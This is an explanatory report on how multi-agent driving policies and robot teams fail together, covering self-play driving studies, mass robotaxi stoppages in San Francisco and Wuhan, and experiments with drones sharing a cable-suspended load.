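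**The copies developed their own rule about who goes first.** The team staged 63 meetings between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the meetings. Hiding the stop lines from the cars changed the outcome only once. The copies were evidently using something other than the stop line to decide who went first, perhaps speed or position, and this worked because both used the same rule. A human driver on the main road would expect to go first and might not slow down.

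Several differences between the projects make it hard to say why Gigaflow scored so much higher. The Tartu networks are about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's. The Transformer trained on 57 years of simulated driving, compared with 9,500 years for Gigaflow. The Tartu team used a map of its own city, while Gigaflow trained on distorted versions of CARLA's maps, so the roads on the CARLA routes differed much more from the Tartu policy's training map than from Gigaflow's.

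Training time cannot fully explain the difference in scores, because the team's second network, which has a simpler design, trained for 630 years and scored 30. The choice of benchmark also matters. On Waymax, the Transformer scored 96.4 and Gigaflow 99.2, a much smaller gap, even though the Transformer collided about five times as often.

### Borrowing human habits

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) have since repeated the human-regularisation experiment with far more simulated driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, they trained policies on 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving, and varied the amount of human driving data used to build the reference policy. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 new scenes in which the policy failed while driving among recorded human road users.

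| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| 10 minutes | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| 30 minutes | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data made little further difference. But the cars left the road about twice as often. The share that reached their goal without either failure therefore barely changed, from 96.7% with no human data to 96.8% with 30 minutes and 97.3% with three hours.

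The collisions also became less severe. Of the collisions the plain self-play policy caused, 23.3% involved a change in speed of more than 15 mph, the level above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. With human data the figure was 2.0%, or about one collision. This is partly because the cars drove more slowly with human data, finishing their trips in an average of 6.4 seconds, compared with 3.8 seconds under plain self-play.

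A comparison with the 2024 experiment suggests that more self-play alone closes much of the gap between a policy's collision rates among copies of itself and among people. In the newer study, a policy trained by plain self-play collided in 1.0% of cases among copies and 2.7% among recorded human drivers, compared with 4.0% and 24.2% in the 2024 experiment. The newer policy trained for about 140 times as many steps and, unlike the older one, lost reward for crashing. The tests also differ, because the newer one always controls the car that made the recording, while the older one picked a car at random.

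Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies directly in recorded human traffic, without self-play. These policies caused collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases in that traffic, but in 0.8% to 1.2% among their own copies. Partner shift can therefore also occur when a policy trained among people meets copies of itself. A robotaxi that learned only from human traffic might be less prepared for a street full of robotaxis, and a large operator needs its cars to handle both kinds of traffic.

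Even the best policies struggled when there was little room for error. In the 200 hardest scenes, the human-regularised versions caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases. Some of these collisions were nearly impossible to avoid because a recorded car cut in abruptly.

SPACeR, the Applied Intuition method that rewards a car for actions a reference model considers likely, draws on much more human driving. It also adds a divergence term, but swaps the two policies, so that it penalises a car for doing things people rarely do rather than for neglecting things they often do. Chang and colleagues scored how closely its cars' movements matched human driving, with 1 as the best possible score. SPACeR scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.716 for human-regularised PPO. The cars' closest simulated paths averaged 4.1 metres from the recorded ones, down from 12.7 with plain self-play.

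SPACeR's cars were hardly any safer, though. According to figures that Wu and colleagues collected, 3.6% of them collided, compared with 3.8% for plain self-play, and slightly more of them left the road than with self-play. A good score for moving like a person does not guarantee a good score for avoiding collisions, or vice versa.

### More varied worlds

TerraZero, which is trained without human driving data, relies on a wider range of training situations. Wu and colleagues included varied cars and rule-following traffic, which help keep copies of the policy from settling into conventions that only they share. They also added construction sites, crashed vehicles and parked buses.

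On nuPlan's standard test, TerraZero scored 94.2, just ahead of Gigaflow's 93.8. Its margin was larger on InterPlan, a benchmark of rare situations such as accident sites and jaywalking pedestrians. TerraZero scored 70.9 there, compared with 63.7 for the best earlier planner and 42.1 for the self-play policy from Distelzweig and colleagues.

These situations may not have been very unfamiliar to the policy. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the situations resemble scenes it had already practised, and they credit that practice for the gain. The result supports putting rare events into training, but it does not show how the policy would respond to an event its designers had not thought of.

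Their test in new places is more convincing. They trained five policies on maps from different sources and scored each on cities it had not seen. A policy trained on only five artificial towns did almost as well as one trained on hundreds of thousands of real scenes. The five policies' average safety scores ranged from 0.722 to 0.740 out of 1. A policy trained only on American streets drove as realistically in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left, as a policy whose training had included the city.

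The left-hand result is less surprising than it sounds, because the map gives the direction of each lane and the policy had already learned to follow lanes. It did not need to learn the new convention from other drivers. Habits that no map records, such as how large a gap people will accept before pulling out, would be a harder test. The safety tests were also limited because the surrounding cars replayed recordings and could not react.

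When TerraZero falls short, it usually fails to make enough progress. In a larger set of InterPlan scenes, it scored 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions but only 67.1 for progress along the route. A car that stops safely in front of an obstacle avoids a collision, but it may block the next car.

### Self-play from images

Gigaflow, TerraZero and the Tartu policies receive an exact list of nearby objects and their positions, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) introduces Gigapixel, a simulator that draws each scene from the driver's viewpoint as plain boxes and lines, fast enough for self-play.

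Training has three stages. A teacher first learns by self-play from the exact list of objects. A student then drives every car using only the simple images, and at each moment the teacher provides the action it would have taken in the student's place. The student learns to recover from its own mistakes, including those that arise when several students meet. Finally, the researchers retrain the part of the network that processes images, using pairs of real photographs and simple drawings of the same scene, and leave the part that plans the driving unchanged.

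Rowe and colleagues tested the result in HUGSIM, a simulator that realistically reconstructs real streets. One network averaged 38.5 when trained by self-play and 35.7 when trained to imitate people. With a simpler planner, self-play scored 33.2 and imitation scored 20.7. The student scored 30.1 when trained as the only learner in each scene, so having it drive every car also helped.

The order reversed in HUGSIM's "Extreme" tier, where other cars try to cause collisions, with the imitating network scoring 32.5 and the self-play network 21.6. Rowe and colleagues found that the imitating network tended to drive fast and outrun its attackers, while the self-play network gave way to them and often got stuck. Across all tiers, the imitating network collided at an average of 5.3 m/s and the self-play network at 2.0 m/s. The self-play network's caution probably makes it the better choice near pedestrians,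 but it also means that one aggressive driver could leave it stranded in the road.

### From simulation to the road

These studies use real-world maps, recorded human movements and, in Gigapixel's case, camera images, but none tested its policies on a physical vehicle. Wu and colleagues describe the difference between simulated and real tyres, suspension and air resistance as an open problem, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that claims about physical driving will have to wait for work on transferring the policies. PlusAI says that self-play trains its truck software to respond calmly and predictably when a negotiation with other drivers fails, but this is the company's description of its own product.

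The studies also do not measure whether one car's failure causes other cars to fail when conditions change, and some of the simulators could not show this. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's simulator removes a car as soon as it crashes or leaves the road, so no wreck remains for other cars to hit. Distelzweig and colleagues end each run when the one car under test fails.

The closest evidence comes from Gigaflow, where Cusumano-Towner and colleagues blocked all but one lane of a highway and sent in a group of cars running copies of one driving policy. Early in training, the cars crashed or got stuck in the outer lanes. By the end of training, all of them merged and passed the obstruction reliably. This suggests that a stopped car would strand few fully trained copies in that scene, but the obstruction was there from the start and every driver ran the same policy.

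In 49% of the collisions in the Tartu team's training records, at least one of the two cars had a crash penalty in the lowest tenth of the range. The figure would have been 19% if the cars had met at random and crashed equally often. The other car's penalty made little difference. Cars with low penalties therefore harmed cars with high ones, but the records do not show whether the harm spread to more cars.

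Researchers could test this in existing simulators, which are fast enough to run the experiment thousands of times. They could make one car stop in an unfamiliar place, leave it there, and count how many more of the other cars stall or crash than in an identical run where it keeps moving. Repeating this with copies of the same policy, with human-like drivers and with a mixture of the two would give an estimate of R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes, for each kind of traffic.

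## Robotaxi fleets that stop together

Driverless taxis have stopped in large numbers on city streets, most seriously Waymo's in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 and Baidu's in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. There is no public evidence that multi-agent training caused either event, or any of the smaller ones before and since. In each city, though, the cars had a single operator and relied on the same remote services.

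### What a driverless car does when it cannot continue

An automated vehicle that cannot safely keep driving needs a fallback that engineers have planned in advance, called a minimal-risk manoeuvre. Ideally, the car leaves the traffic and parks. Otherwise, it stops in its lane and switches on its hazard lights. Pulling over requires working sensors, a free space and often a lane change, so a car with a serious fault may only be able to stop where it is.

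A car that is only uncertain about what to do can request remote assistance instead. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that Waymo's remote staff do not take control of the vehicle. They send it a signal about the safest action, and the car usually then drives on by itself. The car waits for the answer, perhaps at the front of a queue at a junction. A wait of a few seconds causes little disruption, but after 20 minutes the car has blocked a lane without ever starting a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

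For a single car, waiting is usually safer than guessing, because other drivers can go round it. When many cars wait at once, the danger grows faster than the number of cars. Suppose, with invented figures, that a stopped car blocks any given lane 1% of the time, independently of the other lanes. On a street with two lanes in each direction, both lanes in a given direction are then blocked 0.01% of the time. An ambulance using ten such streets meets a full blockage on about one trip in 1,000. If 20 times as many cars stop, each lane is blocked 20% of the time and both lanes 4% of the time, so the ambulance meets a full blockage on about one trip in three.

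Engineers who assess one car's fallback on an otherwise normal street miss what happens when many cars in a fleet stop together. The tow trucks and field staff sent to clear the cars then get stuck in the same traffic.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation owned by PG&E, the local electricity company, contributed to a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can go.

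Waymo (2026) described the day to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) added records from the city's dispatchers and fire department. The sequence below draws on both sources.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals fail. Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them for several hours. |
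| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation, finds a Waymo car blocking traffic and has to move it. |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power. |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual level, and answers slow down. |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a disabled Waymo car stops on the way. |
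| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo's hotline for emergency services about the ambulance. |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers report a Waymo car fully blocking Grant Avenue, on the way to a burning building. Ten minutes later they are still on hold. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service. City staff call again about the ambulance. |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day. |

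The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

The backlog grew as described earlier for remote staff who receive more requests than they can answer. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Even if all 70 had been working that evening and handled only the outage area, each would have had about 12 cars. They also had to serve the rest of the country, and Waymo's whole fleet had more than 2,500 vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

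The emergency hotline also became a bottleneck. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo said at the March hearing that the surge in requests had also slowed the hotline. But the line had been slow before. SFMTA describes an evening in June 2025 when dispatchers made five calls, again without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

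Waymo's cars were still on the streets after it suspended the service. The company told the hearing that it did not cancel trips already under way, because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. Cars returning to a depot may also have had to cross more dark junctions, and each junction could have prompted another request. This may help explain why reports to the city peaked after the suspension. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems.

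### How many cars stalled

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that on 9 January a Waymo representative cited trade secrets in declining to tell regulators the number of stoppages. Three weeks later, Waymo voluntarily released the figure, which was 1,593.

In its account of the hearing, SFCTA reported that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled, but that figure counts stops rather than cars. Only 829 Waymo cars entered the outage area between noon and 11 p.m., and they averaged 1.9 stops each. Some may not have stopped at all, so at most 829 different cars stalled. The exact number has not been published.

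The regulator defines a stoppage as a halt of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. The count is looser in practice. Waymo says it may include cars held up by a congested merge or waiting behind another stationary vehicle, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. The figure therefore overstates how often cars got stuck at dark signals. It also doesn't show how long they were stuck, because a three-minute stop and a two-hour stop each count once.

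Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. This is consistent with the city's figure of 63 manual retrievals, which is 4% of the 1,593 stops. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way.

Waymo emphasises in its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This is compatible with the city's account, because a car that waited a long time for confirmation before crossing could be counted as both a stoppage and a successful crossing. The crossings are good evidence that the cars could usually handle a dark signal, but weak evidence about conditions on the surrounding streets.

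The city's own count is much lower. SFMTA found 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the incident records mention more than one driverless car, and a fifth mention emergency services. In seven incidents, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. SFMTA considers these figures a serious undercount because the staff who would have recorded incidents were busy. Emergency dispatchers received about 40% more calls than usual that day, most of them unrelated to driverless cars.

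### Mostly an overload

Staff overload best explains the stoppages after 5 p.m. The cars had been crossing dark signals since noon, and serious delays began only when requests came in faster than staff could answer them. A single car at a dark signal would have received a prompt answer. Koopman drew the same conclusion, calling the problem an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software.

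The power cut was the common cause of all the requests, and the rule that made cars ask for confirmation was the coupling factor that exposed the whole fleet to it.

In the first days, some experts told Axios that the blackout had probably interrupted mobile service, so cars could not reach remote staff at all. If so, the event was a common-cause failure, and hiring more staff would not have helped. Waymo has since attributed the delays to the volume of requests. Its logs could settle this by showing whether the requests arrived and waited or never arrived.

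Overload can't explain every stop, because the car that blocked the first fire crew did so more than two and a half hours before the surge. There are also signs of a cascade, in which one stalled car held up the next. Waymo lists congestion and waiting behind a stationary vehicle among the reasons for stops, and stalled cars added to the congestion. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 1,593 stops had such a cause, so R, the measure of how far failures spread, is unknown.

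Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, called the event "a compounding loop of unfortunate incidents" (Hoodline, 2025). In this account, fire caused the outage, the outage hampered the cars, and the cars hampered the emergency services. The car at the substation nearly completed the loop because it took up the time of a crew sent to the original fire, but there is no evidence that this prolonged the outage. The delays to the ambulance and fire crews are escalating failures, because Waymo's cars did not cause the emergencies those crews were answering.

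Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote assistance. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo director of product management, said at the hearing that the company can now tell the fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo has also added an alert for sudden rises in these requests.

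This should reduce the overload, but it also removes a safety check. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment. Whether it can safely drop them depends on how often remote staff told a car to wait when it would otherwise have gone. If they almost never did, the check caused the city a lot of trouble while preventing very little. Waymo's accounts of the blackout do not include that number.

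### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Wuhan's police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that Baidu's Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) said at least 100 cars were affected. A Chinese review published 100 days later, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), puts the number at about 80 to 100. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, so most of them either kept driving or were off the road that evening, unless the count is far too low.

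Companies generally design robotaxis to pull over when something goes wrong, as Tech Brew's *the day the robotaxis froze* (2026) notes. These cars instead stopped where they were, some in the fast lane of an expressway with traffic passing on both sides.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that one passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Lu's calls to customer service went unanswered, and after about half an hour a recorded message in the car mentioned a "network issue". The doors opened, but Lu stayed inside because of the traffic. The trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. Another passenger, quoted in *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (凤凰网科技, 2026), pressed the emergency button repeatedly, but the system hung up each time. That passenger got through to customer service after more than 20 calls.

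**Most accounts attribute the stoppage to a lost connection.** The police attributed it to a system failure and said they were still investigating the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. 数智研究社 states as fact that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform and that this triggered a minimal-risk strategy of stopping on the spot.

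Lu's experience supports this explanation. The car left the main carriageway after the SOS system finally responded, so it could still drive once somebody had made contact. Other evidence is less clear. A passenger quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) said the car had been jerky from the start and its screen showed a fault in the driving system, although customer service then blamed the network.

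Baidu could resolve this, but by September it had still not published the cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily. Wuhan's transport bureau had promised in April to publish the findings of its own investigation.

If the cars did lose their cloud connection, the mass stop was a common-cause failure, since cars scattered across the city could rarely have blocked one another. But if the cloud service failed because too many cars were using it, the failure began with an overload. The cars would stop simultaneously in either case, and only Baidu has the server records that could show which happened.

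### The crashes that followed

The stopped robotaxis in Wuhan also caused at least three crashes, according to Futurism's summary of an investigation by Wired. In one, a car suddenly changed lanes to avoid a stationary robotaxi, and the driver behind had little time to react and ran into it. In another, a van hit the back of a robotaxi. The police reported no injuries.

These crashes are the clearest evidence of a cascade in any of the large stoppages, because they would not have happened if the robotaxis had kept moving.

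They also allow a very rough estimate of how far the trouble spread. Three crashes for about 100 stopped cars is 0.03 crashes per stopped car. With R that low, most of the stopped cars caused no crash, and a long chain of collisions was unlikely. But the estimate comes from one evening and leaves out vehicles caught in traffic jams and crashes that nobody filmed or reported. More cars might have crashed in fog or heavier traffic. The drivers who crashed were human, so the figure doesn't show how learned policies would respond to a stopped car nearby.

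Stopping in lane may still have been the lowest-risk option that the cars' software allowed without a connection, but pulling over would have been safer for the drivers behind. A car with working cameras and brakes can find the edge of the road without a cloud server, and a Chinese standard then in preparation would require cars to handle a lost connection safely by themselves, according to 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*.

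The failures in San Francisco and Wuhan therefore need different remedies. More remote staff, or fewer requests from the cars, would have shortened the queue in San Francisco. In Wuhan, extra staff could not have helped cars they were unable to reach. An earthquake might cause both problems at once by knocking out traffic signals and the mobile network, and Koopman called the San Francisco blackout a preview of an earthquake.

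The day after the stoppage, Apollo Go's customer service confirmed that it had suspended rides throughout Wuhan. Operations in other cities also paused. By late June, some had resumed, including those in Shenzhen and Chongqing, but those in Nanjing and Hefei had not. On 3 August, 凤凰网科技 reported that people could again order rides in three Wuhan districts, all away from the centre. Riders in the economic development zone completed trips, while some in Caidian district waited a long time without getting a car. FintecDaily reports that on 18 August Apollo Go updated its terms to list network faults, lost communication and power cuts as known risks that passengers accept when they order a ride.

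### Earlier stalls, and two more in San Francisco

Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had similar trouble on a smaller scale. In June 2022, several of its cars stopped close together in San Francisco and blocked a street for hours. In August 2023, about ten stalled in the city's North Beach district, and Cruise blamed a mobile network congested by crowds at a music festival. If that is right, the overloaded network was the common cause of the stalls. The 2022 event is harder to classify, although cars that stop close together can trap one another.

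City officials documented dozens of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly and holding up traffic in the months before August 2023 (Mexico Business News, *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*). Cruise eventually closed because regulators withdrew its permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, not because of these stoppages.

Wuhan also had earlier warnings. FintecDaily mentions that several Apollo Go cars stopped and caused a jam in July 2024, and that a map fault interrupted the service that August. The map fault probably affected many cars through a single shared cause.

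On 4 July 2026, Waymo's cars got stuck again in San Francisco, this time after a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge. Dozens stalled in the gridlock, and crews had to tow away several that ran out of charge (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). The main problem seems to have been an overload of road space, because the cars spent hours in a queue with other traffic and would have reached a charger on an empty road. There was probably some cascade as well, since each car that ran out of charge became an obstacle that could make the queue longer. Popa does not report how many vehicles the stalled cars held up, or how bad the traffic would have been without them.

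**Flooding on 18 November 2026** was a more obvious common cause. Water covered two lanes of Oak Street at about 10:20 a.m., and a Waymo car stopped in front of it in one of the few lanes that drivers could still use. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) also describes a passenger who had spent an hour and a half in a Waymo car that pulled over about ten times as it met flooded streets. The passenger could no longer reach support and guessed that too many people were calling at once, but could not confirm this from inside one car. If the guess was right, an overload again added to the problems from the common cause.

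Pulling over repeatedly made the trip very slow, but it kept the passenger safe and the lane clear, as a minimal-risk manoeuvre should. The car on Oak Street had the same operator and faced the same storm, but it blocked a lane.

Waymo reacted faster than it had during the blackout. It had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet before the storm, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). On 23 November, St. Clair (2026) reported in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* that Waymo had agreed to stop service before the next storm. Taking cars off the road early works against all three kinds of failure, because cars in a depot cannot block a street, but it is only possible when the event can be predicted, which rules out most power cuts and all earthquakes.

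### When the neighbours are copies

In most of these events, something outside the cars caused the failure. In a San Francisco parking lot in the summer of 2024, however, the problem came from Waymo's cars interacting with one another. Waymo had programmed its cars to honk when another vehicle reversed too close to them, so they honked at each other as they manoeuvred in and out, sometimes in the middle of the night, and woke people living nearby. The company later changed the software.

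The rule makes sense on a street, where such encounters are rare and the other vehicle usually has a human driver who hears the horn and stops. In the lot, nearly every vehicle was another Waymo car with the same rule, and dozens of them were reversing into spaces. Each car did what its designers intended, but they had apparently not considered what would happen when many of the cars gathered in one place.

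This was closest to a common-cause failure, because the cars shared a rule, but the problem appears only when copies meet. It was not a cascade or an overload, since nothing broke down and no car needed a resource that had run out. Cornelisse and colleagues found something similar when policies trained in human traffic caused more collisions among their own copies. Those policies learned their behaviour, whereas Waymo's engineers appear to have added the honking deliberately. Identical cars can therefore interact badly without any multi-agent training, and some self-play in a simulated parking lot might have revealed the problem.

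In the report on the San Francisco hearing, Wang describes a video of a more serious encounter. Three Waymo cars blocked a residential street after two of them seemed to have hit each other and the third seemed to have stopped when it sensed them. If that reading is correct, this was a very small cascade, in which one collision stopped one more car. It also shows how a small failure can block a street when every car responds the same way, whereas at least one of three human drivers would probably have been willing to back up.

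### Why crash rates miss this

At the March hearing, Michael Magee, Waymo's head of government relations for California, said that its cars in San Francisco have 88% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers. This is the company's own figure. Baidu's results for the second quarter of 2026 give a distance, more than 240 million fully driverless kilometres, instead of a crash rate.

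Even if the 88% is exactly right, it covers only crashes that hurt someone. It leaves out delayed ambulances, blocked buses and firefighters having to move empty cars. The collisions in Wuhan would not have counted either, because nobody was hurt.

Counting stoppages per mile would not solve the problem, because an average does not show whether failures happen together. Suppose two fleets of 1,000 cars drive the same distance, and each car blocks a lane for half an hour once every 100 days. In the first fleet the stops are independent, so there are about ten a day and usually none at any given moment. In the second, all 1,000 cars stop during the same half-hour, then run without a stoppage for the next 100 days. Both fleets have the same number of stops per mile and could have the same excellent crash record, but the second can bring a city's traffic to a halt.

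One evening also hardly changes an average taken over all the miles a fleet has driven, even if the cars perform terribly. By the time of the blackout, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver. If the 829 cars in the outage area had each covered 50 miles that day, they would have added about 41,000 miles, or 0.04% of the total.

When a fleet doubles, a single fault can stop twice as many cars, even if crashes per mile stay the same. Waymo has claimed that every car has the experience of the whole fleet. SFMTA replied in an earlier filing that cars that share strengths may also share weaknesses, so one car's error could be thought of as 200 potential errors. Emergency crews have often moved stalled robotaxis by getting in and using the steering wheel and pedals. SFMTA warns that new designs that can only be moved by tow truck could do much more harm in a large failure.

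The stoppages do not refute the crash record. Crashes cause serious injuries every week, while mass stoppages have so far been rare and have caused no reported deaths. A city could reasonably accept occasional evenings of blocked roads in exchange for far fewer serious crashes. Reducing one risk can also increase the other. A car that crosses a junction with failed traffic lights without requesting confirmation is less likely to block it but may be more likely to crash there.

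To make that judgement, the city would need to know the largest number of cars stopped in traffic at one time, how long they blocked each lane, and how long the operator took to clear them. Waymo has the data for 20 December but declined to say at the hearing how long its disabled cars blocked traffic.

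## Robot teams in warehouses, in the air and in laboratories

In a laboratory, researchers can switch off a robot mid-task and watch how the others respond, which would be irresponsible with robotaxis on a public street. The most informative experiment of this kind used three drones carrying a shared load.

### What the robots share

Robots that share a floor get in each other's way. A stalled robot blocks everything behind it in a one-way aisle but may block nothing on an open floor, so R, the average number of further failures per failure, depends on the layout as well as the software. Wheeled robots can at least wait safely, because they stay in place when they stop.

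A drone can't wait like that. If its motors fail, it falls out of the way within seconds but may hit something below, and the others have to keep flying until they can land. In a light show, each drone typically follows a path that programmers wrote in advance, and the rest stay on their own paths if one drops out. An error in a positioning signal they all use could still cause a common-cause failure by pushing many of them off course at once. That would show a weakness in the signal, but it wouldn't show how learned policies respond to a missing neighbour.

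A shared load couples robots more tightly, because the cables pass on force whether or not any software reacts. Sihao Sun of Delft University of Technology says in heise online's *Flying autonomous drones jointly transport loads* that physically connected drones "have to react to each other" and to sudden movements of the load. If n identical drones share the weight equally and one fails while still attached, each of the others has to lift n/(n − 1) times as much as before. That is 50% more in a team of three and 11% more in a team of ten. If a second drone can't lift the extra weight, it fails too, much as a failed power line can overload its neighbours.

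When robots share a computing service, a slow server delays every robot and a crash can stop them all, even if the robots never meet.

### Three drones and one load

Zeng, Matoses Gimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained drones to carry a basket to a chosen position and turn it to a chosen angle. The drones learned and flew as a team. Each drone weighed 0.6 kg, and the 1.4 kg basket hung from three one-metre cables.

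The drones learned entirely in simulation, in 17 hours on one consumer graphics card. The critic used in training had access to the whole scene, but each drone's policy received only that drone's state, its number in the team, the position and angle of the load, and the target. The drones exchanged no messages. The policy output an acceleration and a rate of rotation 100 times a second, and a conventional controller converted these into rotor speeds. The controller also used the drone's sensors to estimate the pull of the cable and correct for it.

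The drones could coordinate this way because they can get information from the load. If the basket sags on one side, for example, the drones on that side aren't pulling enough. Policies that also received the other drones' states learned about equally well in training, so the extra information made little difference under normal conditions.

In a real flight, the researchers took over one drone with a conventional controller and commanded it to pull 0.7 metres outwards, then push 0.3 metres inwards. The other two compensated. The researchers also switched that drone off in flight, so it hung from its cable beneath the basket. The remaining two kept the load in the air, turned it by 180 degrees, lowered it by half a metre and moved it a metre sideways. They could no longer control how the basket rolled about the line between their two cables, which is impossible with only two drones, whatever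 software they run.

Zeng and colleagues compared this policy with one that received the states of all three drones. The table shows the average (root-mean-square) error in the load's position and angle.

| Simulated test | Policy without teammates' states | Policy with teammates' states |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue drone pushes and pulls | 0.28 m, 8.9° | 0.42 m, 30.1° |
| One drone dies, then the load gets new targets | 0.67 m, 50.3° | 1.50 m, 73.4° |

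After the failure, the fully informed drones swung the load so hard that the failed drone beneath it repeatedly hit the ground. Zeng and colleagues do not report that either working drone crashed. The other policy also had large errors, partly because it had lost control of one rotation and partly because the measure includes errors while the load is travelling to its new target.

The conference paper describes this comparison alongside its real flights. Zeng (2025), in a master's thesis with the same title, explains that the comparison was run in simulation for safety, so the fully informed policy was never tested in real flight with a failed drone. For each policy, the thesis shows one simulated run with a rogue drone and two with a dead one, but does not give the total number of runs. It also shows one real flight in which the less informed policy survived a failure, which is too little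 to show how often it would do so.

**Why more information made the team fragile** probably comes down to what the policy had practised. The two versions can be written as

without teammates' states: aᵢ = π(load, target, own state)

with teammates' states: aᵢ = π(load, target, own state, teammates' states)

During training, the simulator ended a run whenever a drone came too close to the ground or a cable reached an extreme angle, so the fully informed policy can hardly ever have encountered a teammate hanging below the load. When this happened, both healthy drones at once received accurate readings that were far outside their training, and the network had never learned how to use them. Drones without this information could detect the failure only because the load was tilted and out of place, which they had practiced correcting throughout training.

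The oscillation may also arise because the drones react to each other. When one fully informed drone moves to steady the load, the other responds to both the load and that movement, and their corrections could amplify each other. Zeng and colleagues did not test this separately.

Neither policy had practised with dead drones, so this result doesn't establish that robots are always safer knowing less about each other. A fully informed policy trained with dead drones might learn to recognise a dead teammate at once, without having to infer the loss from the load. The critic also needed information about the whole team during training. When the researchers limited it to what a single drone could observe, learning went worse and eventually collapsed.

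All three drones also still relied on the same motion-capture cameras around the room for the load's position, so a camera failure could have left the whole team without it. Zeng and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation, since few places outside a laboratory have such cameras.

They conclude that not relying on neighbours' states helps prevent cascading failures. The flight is consistent with that, since one drone failed and the other two did not. But the other two also needed motors strong enough to go from lifting about 1.07 kg each, including their own weight, to about 1.6 kg. With a much heavier basket, all three might have come down under either policy.

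### Teams that lose robots or radio contact

Two simulation studies from 2022 help to separate the effect of practice from the effect of information.

In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Aggregates of Minimalistic Robots* (2022), Bloom, Mukherjee and Pinciroli had four or eight wheeled robots grip a cylinder and carry it to a goal. Like Zeng's drones, the robots sent no messages and influenced each other only through the object. Some teams trained without failures, while others trained in runs where up to half the robots could fail. The researchers then tested each team over 500 runs in which up to 25%, 50% or 75% of the robots could fail.

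Bloom and colleagues compared four learning methods. DDPG and TD3, which adjust each wheel's speed by any amount within a range, held up better than DQN and DDQN, which choose from nine fixed combinations. The gap widened as more robots failed. Training with failures helped DQN and DDQN, but the benefit for DDPG and TD3 was unclear. The success rates are presented as charts, without exact figures.

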